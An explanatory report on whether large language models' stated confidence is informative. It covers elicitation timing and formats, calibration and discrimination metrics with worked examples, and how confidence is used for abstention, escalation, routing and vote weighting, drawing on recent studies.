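# Whether language models' stated confidence says anything about their own capabilities

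## What stated confidence is and what its users assume

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Developers therefore often ask a model how likely it is to be right and let software act on the reply. Suppose a company answers questions with two models, one cheap and one expensive. A user asks what year a treaty came into force. The prompt also asks for a confidence, so the cheap model writes a year and adds "80%". The company's software can use that number to decide whether to send the user the answer, pass the question to the expensive model, or decline to answer.

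Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, set out a rule for this situation with two confidence thresholds. The system returns the answer if confidence is above the upper threshold, sends the question to a larger model if it is between the two (escalation), and declines to answer if it is below the lower one (abstention). With thresholds of 70% and 30%, the user gets the cheaper model's answer about the treaty, but with an upper threshold of 90%, the question goes to the larger model. Zellinger and colleagues computed their scores from token probabilities (explained below) rather than from a written number, but the rule accepts any score between 0 and 1.

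Other systems use confidence to compare models. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) defines routing as picking one model from a pool for each question. This report uses "routing" for choices the system makes before any model has answered. In vote weighting, several models answer and the system gives more weight to the confident ones.

### Stated confidence and three other signals

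Stated confidence is the probability, yes/no reply or phrase that a model writes when someone asks how likely it is to be right. Most papers call it verbalised confidence. In an early demonstration, *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to write a percentage or a word such as "medium" after its answer to an arithmetic problem. The form varies widely between studies and can vary within one. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked the same models for a whole number from 0 to 100, for one of five labels running from certainty to no idea, and for a choice between answering and passing.

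Researchers also estimate a model's uncertainty without asking the model to state it. *Confidence over Time* (2026) sorts the existing methods into four groups. One is stated confidence, and the others use token probabilities, agreement among repeated samples, and the model's internal states.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software with access to these probabilities can read off the probability of the answer. This works well when the answer is a single letter in a multiple-choice test. It is harder for longer answers because, as Lin and colleagues pointed out, the probabilities describe uncertainty about wording. If a claim can be phrased in many ways, each phrasing may have a low probability even when nearly all the probability goes to phrasings of that claim. One way around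 this is to ask the model whether its answer is true and read the probability of the token "True". The prompt then resembles a request for stated confidence, but the number still comes from the model's computed probabilities, not from what it writes.

Measuring agreement among samples requires only the model's text output. The system asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and checks how many of the answers mean the same thing. The drawback is the extra computation, since the method usually requires 10 to 20 candidate answers per question, according to *No Answer Needed* (2025).

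A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe that used one vector of activations, taken at the last token of the prompt, to predict whether the code the model was about to write would pass its tests. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.881. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. Predicting from prompt length alone gave 0.657. A trained probe takes little compute to run, but it needs access to the model's internals, and training it requires examples with known outcomes.

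Stated confidence avoids most of these demands. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that the model can write its score alongside the answer in a single generation. Stated confidence also works with commercial models whose providers do not release token probabilities. This convenience probably explains much of its popularity, because its record against the alternatives is not strong. Moslem and Kelleher's survey describes a benchmark of eight methods for deciding when a small model should hand over to a large one. In that benchmark, probes and a measure based on token probabilities did better than self-reported confidence.

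One confidence signal cannot stand in for another. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with token probabilities in 30 models. Averaged over each combination of task, model and prompt, the two had a correlation of 0.48. Question by question, the correlation was only 0.135 on average, and decisions about single answers depend on this second figure. In five small Qwen2.5 models, Ghosh and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.086 between stated confidence and the other signals they measured, sample agreement and probes. A good result for a probe therefore gives little reason to trust the confidence the same model states.

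A reasoning model is one trained to write a long chain of thought before it replies. When a prompt asks only for its confidence, it may first work out the answer in the chain of thought (inline solving), so the confidence it states is based on an attempt rather than being a forecast.

### Three claims about the number

People who call a model's confidence "good" may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for the others.

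One claim is aggregate calibration, meaning that the number is right on average. Under the standard definition, given by Lin and colleagues, a fraction *p* of the answers to which a model assigns probability *p* should be correct. If the cheap model writes "80%" on a thousand questions, about 800 of those answers should be right.

Another assumption is that stated confidence is higher on the questions the model gets right than on those it gets wrong, which is called item-level discrimination. Neither this property nor calibration guarantees the other. A model that gets 70 of 100 questions right and states 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. If it instead states 99% on the 70 right answers and 95% on the 30 wrong ones, it separates them perfectly but is overconfident, with an average confidence of almost 98%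 and an accuracy of 70%.

Results from Ghosh and colleagues come close to the uninformative case. On 842 test questions, stated confidence had a smaller expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) than agreement among samples, 0.037 against 0.070. But sample agreement had twice the resolution, a measure of how far accuracy differs between groups of answers with different confidence. It also had a better Brier score, which reflects both calibration and resolution. Stated confidence had a low calibration error largely because, after adjustment, it mostly stayed near the models' overall accuracy of 28%. In nine of ten combinations of model and benchmark, it never rose above 50%.

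The most demanding claim about stated confidence is that it reflects the model's own abilities and not just the question. Some questions are hard for nearly every model, so a model could state sensible confidences by judging how hard a question looks, without any information about its own strengths. That part of confidence is shared difficulty. The self-specific signal is whatever remains that is informative about this model and not about others. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, use "individuated metacognition" for a stricter version of this idea. They mean a model's capacity to assess its own capabilities on a particular question, in a way specific to that model, beyond what a shared signal explains, and without exercising those capabilities, which rules out inline solving.

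In this made-up example, confidence satisfies the first two claims but fails this one. Models A and B answer the same 100 questions. Both get 60 easy questions right and 20 hard ones wrong. On the remaining 20, which are disputed, A gets ten right and B gets the other ten right. Each model writes "100%" on the easy questions, "0%" on the hard ones and "50%" on the disputed ones. Each number exactly matches the share of those questions the model gets right. The numbers also separate right answers from wrong ones very well, with an AUROC of about 0.98. But A and B write the same number on every question, so their confidence doesn't show which of them to believe when they differ.

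The vocabulary makes these claims easier to confuse. Moran and Whiting note that the literature uses "calibration" in a frequency sense, meaning that stated rates match observed accuracy, and in a discriminatory sense, meaning that answers given with higher confidence are more likely to be correct. They use the discriminatory sense throughout, while Lin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use the frequency sense. In this report, "calibration" on its own means aggregate calibration.

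### What each use requires

Moran and Whiting write that routing, abstention and vote weighting (which they call ensemble weighting) all rest on the assumption that a model's stated confidence is informative about its capability on the question at hand. This fairly describes what users of these methods believe. But the methods do not all need the belief to be true in the same sense, and a failure that ruins one method can barely affect another.

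Abstention requires a model's confidence to rank that model's own answers, because the system keeps the highest-ranked answers and drops the rest. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real systems with an ideal one that accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. If a model is right on 70% of questions, the ideal system could answer 70% of them without error. If it had to answer 80%, it would be right on 87.5% of those. Ranking errors are one of several reasons real systems fall short of this ideal, and adjusting the confidence values while keeping their order does little to help. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) states more generally that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves selective accuracy unchanged. For example, squaring every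 confidence turns 80% into 64% but keeps the same answers in the most confident half.

This holds as long as the operator sets the threshold by the share of questions to answer, or tunes it on questions with known answers. A fixed threshold calculated from the stakes requires accurate confidence values as well as a good ranking. In one of their prompts, Ghosh and colleagues offered one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for a pass. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2 points on average, so answering is better than passing only when *p* is above two thirds. An answer with a true 80% chance of being right earns 0.4 points on average. If the model writes "80%" on answers that are right only 60% of the time, each one loses 0.2 points on average, but the system keeps answering because 80% is above the threshold.

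Escalation has the same needs, but the expensive model must also have a reasonable chance of doing better, or the extra money is wasted. Zellinger and colleagues note that small and large models tend to fail on the same questions, so they let the small model abstain early instead of passing every doubtful question to a larger one. If low confidence reflects difficulty that both models share, it will still flag many of the cheap model's errors, but it will be a poorer guide to which of those errors the expensive model would fix.

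Routing requires more of stated confidence, because the system compares numbers from different models. In Zhou, Leonardis and Feng's *Agora* (2026), models bid for each step of a task before carrying it out. A model's bid rises with its confidence and falls with its cost, and the highest bid wins. Suppose two models have equal costs. One writes "90%" and is right 60% of the time at that level, while the other writes "75%" and is right 75% of the time. If the system uses the raw numbers, the first model wins the step even though it is less likely to be right. Zhou and colleagues warn about assigning important steps to overconfident but incompetent agents, and they adjust each model's confidence against known results before the auction.

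The adjustment puts the models on a common scale, but it does not add a self-specific signal where there was none. In the example of A and B, the numbers are already perfectly calibrated and comparable. A router that picks the more confident model, and tosses a coin when they tie, gets 70 questions right on average, the same as either model alone. A router that always picked the right model on the 20 disputed questions would get 80, and the whole gain from routing comes from those questions. If one model is better overall, an ordinary benchmark will show that without either model's stated confidence.

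Vote weighting also puts several models' numbers into one calculation, so errors of scale can compound. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, start from a standard formula for two models that give the same answer with confidences *c*₁ and *c*₂. If the two are independent sources of evidence, the chance that the shared answer is right is

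*c*₁*c*₂ / (*c*₁*c*₂ + (1 − *c*₁)(1 − *c*₂)).

If two models give the same answer with 80% confidence each, their combined confidence is 94%. If each is actually right only 60% of the time, the combined figure should be 69%. Elahi and colleagues therefore recalibrate each model's confidence before combining them. They found the combined figure was still too high, because models that had exchanged arguments were no longer independent, so they reduced it by a discount fitted to separate data. The combined figure would also be too high for two models that had never exchanged arguments if both responded mainly to how hard a question looks. When the models give different answers, weighting them by confidence helps only if the weights favour the model that is right on that question, as in routing.

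| Use | What the system decides | Must confidence rank the model's own answers? | Must the values be right? | Must the signal be self-specific? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Whether to return an answer | Yes | Only for a threshold fixed in advance | No |
| Escalation | Whether to pay for a stronger model | Yes | Only for a threshold fixed in advance | Not to catch likely errors, though it helps to find those the stronger model would fix |
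| Routing | Which model takes the question | Yes, but this is not enough | Yes, at least enough to compare models | Yes |
| Vote weighting | How much each model's answer counts | Yes, but this is not enough | Yes, since errors compound | Yes, where the models disagree |

How much a finding should worry users depends on what they use stated confidence for. Moran and Whiting found almost no self-specific signal in the 20 models they tested. This is a serious problem for routing by stated confidence, but a much smaller one for a system that uses it only to determine when to withhold an answer.

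They also explain why studies can reach different conclusions without contradicting each other. One study may find that a model's confidence matches its accuracy on average, while another finds that the same model's confidence is poor at ranking its correct answers above its wrong ones. Neither result shows whether the confidence is specific to that model. Studies also differ in whether the model states its confidence before or after working out an answer, which changes what the number can reflect.

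## When and how to ask a model for its confidence

A developer can ask a model for its confidence before it attempts a question (in-advance confidence) or after it has produced an answer (after-the-fact confidence). In the treaty example, the company's software could ask the cheap model how likely it is to get the year right, or let it write a year and then ask how likely that year is to be correct. Both replies are percentages, but the first estimates the model's chance of answering correctly, while the second estimates the chance that a particular answer is correct.

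### Before or after the answer

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write the two as conditional probabilities. In-advance confidence is an estimate of

P(correct | question),

the chance that the model will answer this question correctly. After-the-fact confidence is an estimate of

P(correct | question, reasoning, answer),

the chance that one particular answer is correct, given the reasoning that led to it.

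In-advance and after-the-fact confidence differ because a model usually picks its tokens with some randomness, so it may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the cheap model writes the right year on six attempts out of ten. The best in-advance confidence is then 60%. After-the-fact confidence can depend on the year the model wrote, so ideally it would be 100% on the six right attempts and 0% on the four wrong ones, which also averages 60%. Stating 60% every time gives a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, the best score any fixed number can get, while the ideal after-the-fact values score 0. A worse score for in-advance confidence therefore doesn't always mean poor self-assessment, because part of the error comes from chance that no forecast could remove.

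Real models are far from this ideal. Finlay and colleagues trained two models to state both numbers in a single response. On questions unlike the training data, the smaller model's confidence rose by only about 5 percentage points on average after a right answer and fell by only 3.6 points after a wrong one.

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared confidence before and after answering in seven models that had no such training. The first prompt told the model not to solve the problem, but to think briefly about the number of steps and the ways it might fail, and then to output only a percentage. The model then received the same problem to solve, and a last prompt asked for the probability that its answer was correct. Kale used 1,800 questions in each of three domains and turned off the randomness in the models' replies, so the before-and-after gap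 mostly reflects what a model gains from having an answer to assess.

| Model | Domain | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Factual recall | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Factual recall | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
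| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Five open models, average | Factual recall | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Five open models, average | Logic | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Five open models, average | Mathematics | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Confidence stated after answering was modestly better than confidence stated in advance. Counting the open models separately, it had a lower calibration error in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and domain, and a higher AUROC in 20. Many of the individual gains are no larger than the variation between Kale's repeated runs, so the evidence is mainly the consistency of the gains. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most uneven. In mathematics, its confidence was uninformative in advance but quite good once it had worked through the problem, while in logic its confidence ranked its answers better before it attempted them. The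 calibration errors would probably differ on an ordinary benchmark, because Kale selected questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of the total.

Asking afterwards also costs 2.3 to 2.5 times as much, by Kale's estimate, because the model has to write a full answer first. Kale avoids this by training a probe to predict the post-answer score from activations recorded before the answer. The extra cost hardly matters for abstention and escalation, which need the cheap model's answer anyway, but routing has to rely on confidence obtained before the model answers.

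### A percentage, a yes or no, or a phrase

When asked for their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, models use very few of the 101 possible values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on three datasets and found that the three most common values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of replies. Kumaran (2026) reports an extreme case in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, wrote "100" in 292 of 296 usable replies on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, but got only 60% of those questions right.

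An operator can correct the overconfidence by reading "100" as 60%, but no correction can rank answers that have the same score. An operator who wanted to withhold the least certain fifth of Gemma's answers could not identify them. The AUROC was 0.502, almost exactly chance.

Asking for confidence on a coarser scale may work better. Dai and Wang found that a scale from 0 to 20 improved on the usual 0 to 100. They used a measure from psychology of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, relative to performance on the task itself. Sharply narrowing the range made the results worse. Models still tended to give round numbers when the range had irregular endpoints.

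An operator who asks for a yes/no reply can't choose how confident the model must be to say "yes". The operator also doesn't know where the model's threshold is, and the wording of the prompt can move it. Kumaran showed models their own earlier answers and asked whether to give each one to a user or abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 72% of a set of factual questions when the prompt urged caution and warned that some questions had no correct option, and on 35% without that passage. So a "yes" can't simply mean "more likely right than wrong".

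The loss in ranking can be small, though, when the model's percentages are weak to begin with. Under the cautious prompt, GPT-4o stood by 35% of its right answers and 15% of its wrong ones. For a two-way reply, AUROC is one half plus half the difference between those shares, or about 0.60 here. GPT-4o's percentages had an AUROC of 0.61 on the same questions.

Phrases are easy for people to read, but their meaning shifts. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied hedges such as "I think" and "it is likely" in 13 models on 11 datasets. They measured the confidence that a model in effect attaches to each phrase, rather than assuming that it uses the phrase as people do. To do this, they averaged sample agreement across the sentences in which the model used the phrase. Sample agreement here is the share of further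 answers that did not contradict the sentence.

Within one task this value was fairly stable. When Liu and Cohan used it to predict agreement on new questions from the same dataset, the average error ranged from 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On other datasets the error was larger for every model, rising from 0.11 to 0.26 for GPT-5. Different phrases also had similar values, even though agreement on individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1. The order of the phrases looked consistent across tasks, but for most models much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. Without the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. If a model writes "likely" in answers about both chemistry and history, the word may not stand for the same confidence in each.

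A closed list of phrases avoids some of this. Kumaran gave models ten phrases with a range for each, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). The phrases separated right from wrong answers better than percentages did in five of eight combinations of model and dataset, and worse in the other three. The two formats also ranked answers differently, with a rank correlation of 0.36 to 0.51 on the factual questions. No format is best for every model, and a result obtained with one format may not hold for another.

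### What the stated number reports

A language model might assess its answer only when asked for its confidence, or it might assess the answer while processing it and retrieve that assessment when asked. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these possibilities mainly in Gemma 3 27B, on trivia questions. The prompt gave the question, the model's earlier answer and a line break, followed by instructions for rating the answer, and ended with "Confidence:". A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break cannot depend on the request that follows. If those activations already contain information about confidence, the model computed it before processing the request.

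One experiment used steering, which means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations to see how its output changes. The researchers averaged the activations at the line break over 25 answers with high stated confidence and subtracted the average over 25 with low stated confidence. Adding this vector at the line break on other questions raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. Steering at the final colon also changed the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

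For patching, the researchers first replaced the model's representation of the answer with an average over other answers, and confidence fell to the lowest level. They then restored the original activations at a single position. Restoring them at the line break in one layer brought back 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring them at the next token brought back none. Confidence also moved with the activations when the researchers transplanted them between questions. For example, giving a high-confidence answer the line-break activations of a low-confidence one lowered its rating.

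Attention lets later tokens draw on earlier ones, so blocking it between particular tokens shows which route the information takes. With a short prompt, blocking attention from the final colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control block did. Blocking it from the colon to the line break changed about 21%. Blocking it from the line break to the answer changed about 20%, and this had its effect in earlier layers than the colon-to-line-break block. This order suggests that the model gathers and stores information about the answer at the line break, then retrieves it when the rating is requested.

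These effects are partial, since each cut left most ratings unchanged. With a longer prompt, blocking the direct link between the line break and the colon had no effect, probably because the information also travelled through the tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues regard storage and retrieval as the main route but not the only one. They found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and, for the most part, in the reasoning model Magistral Small 24B, where information about confidence was also spread through the chain of thought. These findings all concern confidence stated after answering, whereas a model asked in advance has no answer to assess.

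The stored information contains more than a summary of token probabilities. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret this extra information as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Even so, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than average token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75.

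Kumaran's later study, which used abstention prompts, suggests what the extra information is. Each model answered a question and then, in a separate call, stated how likely its answer was to be correct. Kumaran told it only afterwards that it could withhold the answer. He calculated how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and how well it separated answers the model later kept from those it withheld. Over 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and format, the AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the decision to keep or withhold an answer than for correctness. For calibrated token probabilities, the average difference was indistinguishable from zero.

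The tests covered four models answering without reasoning (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) and four answering with reasoning (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its thinking mode). Stated confidence was still somewhat informative about correctness, with AUROCs from about 0.5 to 0.77.

Stated confidence could predict a model's decision to answer or withhold better than it predicts correctness even if it were only a noisy estimate of correctness. This would happen if the model withheld every answer whose confidence fell below some threshold. To test whether stated confidence contains anything more, Kumaran took the ratings of the four models that answered without reasoning and removed the part that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted the later decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness only at about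 chance, at 0.49. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence largely reflects the model's readiness to commit to its answer. The test is less conclusive for reasoning models, because their token probabilities at the end of a chain of thought are a poor guide to correctness.

These results could also have a simpler explanation: the model makes the same mistake twice. If it wrongly judges an answer to be correct, it will state high confidence and later stand by the answer, even though it is trying to estimate correctness both times. Under either explanation, a model standing by its answer does not independently confirm the confidence it stated.

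The first study locates a stored assessment just after the answer, and the second examines the same place in Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. Before the model had seen the abstention prompt, probes there predicted whether it would later abstain with AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.94, but predicted correctness with only 0.64 and 0.66. So these models seem to form an assessment of their answers without being asked, but it predicts what they will do much better than whether they are right. The same researcher led both studies, and only Gemma 3 27B appears in both, so the combined account needs testing by other researchers and on other models.

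### A recommended procedure

1. Ask after the answer unless the system must choose a model before any has answered.
2. Make the request in a separate call, so that it cannot affect the answer. Include the question and the full response, and ask for the probability that the answer is correct. For in-advance confidence, ask for the number alone and record whether the model reasoned first, because it may have solved the question.
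3. Try at least two formats, such as a 0–20 scale and a closed list of phrases with stated ranges, on a few hundred questions with known answers from the intended task. Keep the one that better separates right answers from wrong ones.
4. Fix the wording, and repeat the trial whenever the model, the prompt or the type of question changes.

The most obvious sign of a bad elicitation, visible before any scoring, is that one or two values account for nearly all replies. This can also happen when the model chooses from a closed list of options. Magistral, for example, chose "Almost certain" about 92% of the time.

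Missing replies are easier to overlook. Gemma 4 gave a usable percentage for only 296 of 500 MMLU-Pro questions. Its accuracy was 60% on those 296 but 49% on all 500, so dropping the rest made the model look more accurate than it was.

Another warning sign is that the ratings change a lot when the model rates the same answers again. Gemma 3's ratings in two runs with slightly different prompts had a correlation of 0.63, so any single rating contains considerable noise. A user can also test the model by pasting in a few plainly wrong answers. If the stated confidence barely falls, the model is probably not rating the answer at all.

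## Measuring aggregate calibration and item-level discrimination

To compare two formats, prompts or models, a developer has to score the confidence each one produces on questions with known answers. Let *c*ᵢ be the confidence, between 0 and 1, that a model states on question *i*, and let *y*ᵢ be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Most published results use at least one of the measures below.

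Expected calibration error (ECE) measures aggregate calibration. Researchers sort the *n* answers into groups with similar confidence and take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ / *n*) × |accuracyₘ − average confidenceₘ|,

where *n*ₘ is the number of answers in group *m*.

The Brier score averages the squared error over single answers, so it needs no groups:

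Brier = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ (*c*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)².

AUROC measures item-level discrimination. With *R* right answers and *W* wrong ones, there are *R* × *W* pairs to compare:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / (*R* × *W*).

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, while the other two scores also depend on their values.

### Two models with the same accuracy

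Suppose two models, A and B, each get 70 of 100 questions right. A states 70% confidence in every answer. B states 99% confidence in its 70 right answers and 90% in its 30 wrong ones.

All of A's answers fall into one group, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so its ECE is 0. Every pair of answers is tied in confidence, so its AUROC is 0.5. Its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

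B's answers form two groups. Confidence is 0.01 too low in the first and 0.90 too high in the second, so the ECE is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.277. Every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, so the AUROC is 1. The Brier score is 0.7 × 0.01² + 0.3 × 0.90² = 0.243.

| Model | ECE (0 is best) | AUROC (1 is best) | Brier score (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
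| B | 0.277 | 1.0 | 0.243 |

A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for picking out errors. Although B is badly calibrated, an operator can remove all 30 errors without losing any right answers by withholding every answer with confidence below 95%. A is better for estimating how many errors to expect, because its confidence gives the right number, while B's average confidence of 96% would lead the operator to expect far too few.

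The Brier score favours A, although B is much more useful for abstention. A standard decomposition shows why. If each group contains the answers with one particular stated confidence, then

Brier = calibration penalty − resolution + accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

The calibration penalty is the average squared gap between a group's confidence and its accuracy. Resolution is the average squared difference between a group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. The Brier score is 0 − 0 + 0.21 for A and 0.243 − 0.21 + 0.21 for B. B has the highest resolution possible at its accuracy, but its calibration penalty is slightly larger than its resolution. Recalibration can remove that penalty by replacing 99% with 100% and 90% with 0%, which lowers B's Brier score to 0. It can't improve A's score, because A's confidence is the same on every item.

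The last term in the decomposition depends only on accuracy. It is 0.25 for a model that gets half the questions right and 0.0475 for one that gets 95% right. A model can therefore get a better Brier score on an easier test even if its stated confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Some models do badly on both calibration and discrimination. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of them but got only 57.2% right, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. On the same questions, a score based on how widely the model spread its probabilities over possible first tokens had an AUROC of 0.701, and the best probe reached 0.837, so the questions did not prevent better discrimination.

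### How a good score can mislead

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how researchers group the answers. They often use ten groups of equal width, with the top group covering confidences from 90% to 100%. But models use only a few values, and Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that most stated confidences were between 80% and 100%. Most answers therefore fall into two of the ten groups, and within each group, overconfidence on some answers can cancel out underconfidence on others.

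Suppose a model states 91% confidence on 50 answers, all of them right, and 99% on 50 others, of which 45 are right. If both confidence values fall in the same group, average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. If they fall in separate groups, confidence differs from accuracy by 9 percentage points in each, and the ECE is 0.09. The AUROC is 0.24, below the 0.5 expected by chance, because all five wrong answers have the higher confidence.

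Using many small groups causes the opposite problem. Suppose a model states 70% confidence in each of ten answers, and each answer has a true 70% chance of being right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but chance alone will produce an average gap of about 0.11 between the group's stated confidence and its accuracy. With 100 answers, the average gap is still about 0.04. A small difference in ECE between two models may therefore be due to chance if the test had only a few hundred questions.

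Some benchmarks report the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root. It penalises large gaps more than ECE does and is never smaller than ECE for the same groups. B's RMS calibration error is 0.49 and its ECE is 0.277, so a ranking should not mix the two measures.

AUROC can mislead when researchers pool easy and hard datasets. Suppose a model writes "90%" on all 100 questions in an easy dataset and gets 90 right. It then writes "30%" on all 100 questions in a hard dataset and gets 30 right. Within each dataset, its AUROC is 0.5. Pooling them gives 120 right answers and 80 wrong ones, which make 9,600 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 90 × 70 = 6,300 pairs, and another 3,000 pairs are tied and count as half. The pooled AUROC is (6,300 + 1,500) / 9,600 = 0.81 because the model's confidence is lower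 on the harder dataset, even though it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within either dataset.

Pooling can also hide poor calibration. If a model always states 70% confidence and gets 50% right on one dataset and 90% on another of the same size, its ECE is 0.20 on each but 0 on the two combined. ActuIA's *GPT more confident on difficult tasks where it makes the most mistakes* describes a preregistered 2026 study of GPT-4o, ChatGPT and o3 that reported both an overall ECE and how overconfidence changed with difficulty. The study found that confidence was least reliable on the hard tasks.

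Xiong and colleagues scored each dataset separately and then averaged the scores, which avoids the pooling problem between datasets but not within a dataset that mixes easy and hard topics.

AUROC also becomes unreliable when a model makes few errors. If the model gets 95 of 100 questions right, AUROC compares its confidence on those answers with its confidence on only five wrong ones. The standard error is about 0.13 when confidence is uninformative, so an AUROC of 0.6 on such a test is weak evidence of discrimination.

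### What the studies of 2022 and 2023 measured

Three early studies are often cited for different conclusions about whether a language model's confidence indicates that its answer is right. The studies elicited different kinds of responses from the models and scored them differently.

Researchers at Anthropic reached the most favourable verdict in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). They studied models of up to 52 billion parameters, most of which had no training as chat assistants. In their best-known experiment, they gave the models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and read the probability the models assigned to each letter. They measured calibration by expected calibration error (ECE), using ten groups of equal size. The largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved further when the prompt included a few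 solved examples.

The results depended heavily on the question format. Replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. The models also never stated a confidence, so the result concerns their token probabilities.

Kadavath and colleagues also scored the models' own answers by the probability the models assigned to "True". This score was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50% without examples in the prompt, but reasonably well calibrated with 20. The examples improved calibration more than AUROC, so they seem to have helped more with matching scores to actual accuracy than with separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

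In a third experiment, the researchers studied in-advance confidence by training an additional output on the model to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. When they trained the largest model's predictor only on trivia questions, it resembled B, ranking arithmetic problems very well (AUROC 0.928) but giving poor probabilities (Brier score 0.194). After they trained it on arithmetic and other tasks as well, the AUROC rose to 0.987 and the Brier score fell to 0.042. The researchers also tried having the model write its in-advance confidence as a percentage, but they saw no major gains in early experiments and continued with the trained output.

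Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is used to turn language models into chat assistants. The model's token probabilities were poorly calibrated until the researchers softened them all by the same amount. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested whether chat models were better calibrated when they wrote down their confidence. They gave five models 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. In the simplest version, the model wrote its best guess and a probability in a single reply. In others, it offered up to four guesses, stated its confidence in a second turn, or chose a phrase such as "Likely".

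In practice, Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with sample agreement, though their result is usually summarized as showing that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities, often cutting ECE by half. Most of the models were commercial ones that did not release token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them by drawing ten samples and taking the share that agreed with the most common answer.

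Their "AUC" is the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage, and they did not report AUROC. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers as it withholds its least confident answers. This area is on a different scale from AUROC because it equals the model's accuracy when confidence is uninformative. A would therefore score 0.70. B would score about 0.95. The table gives the results on trivia questions for the simplest version, in which the model gives one guess and one probability.

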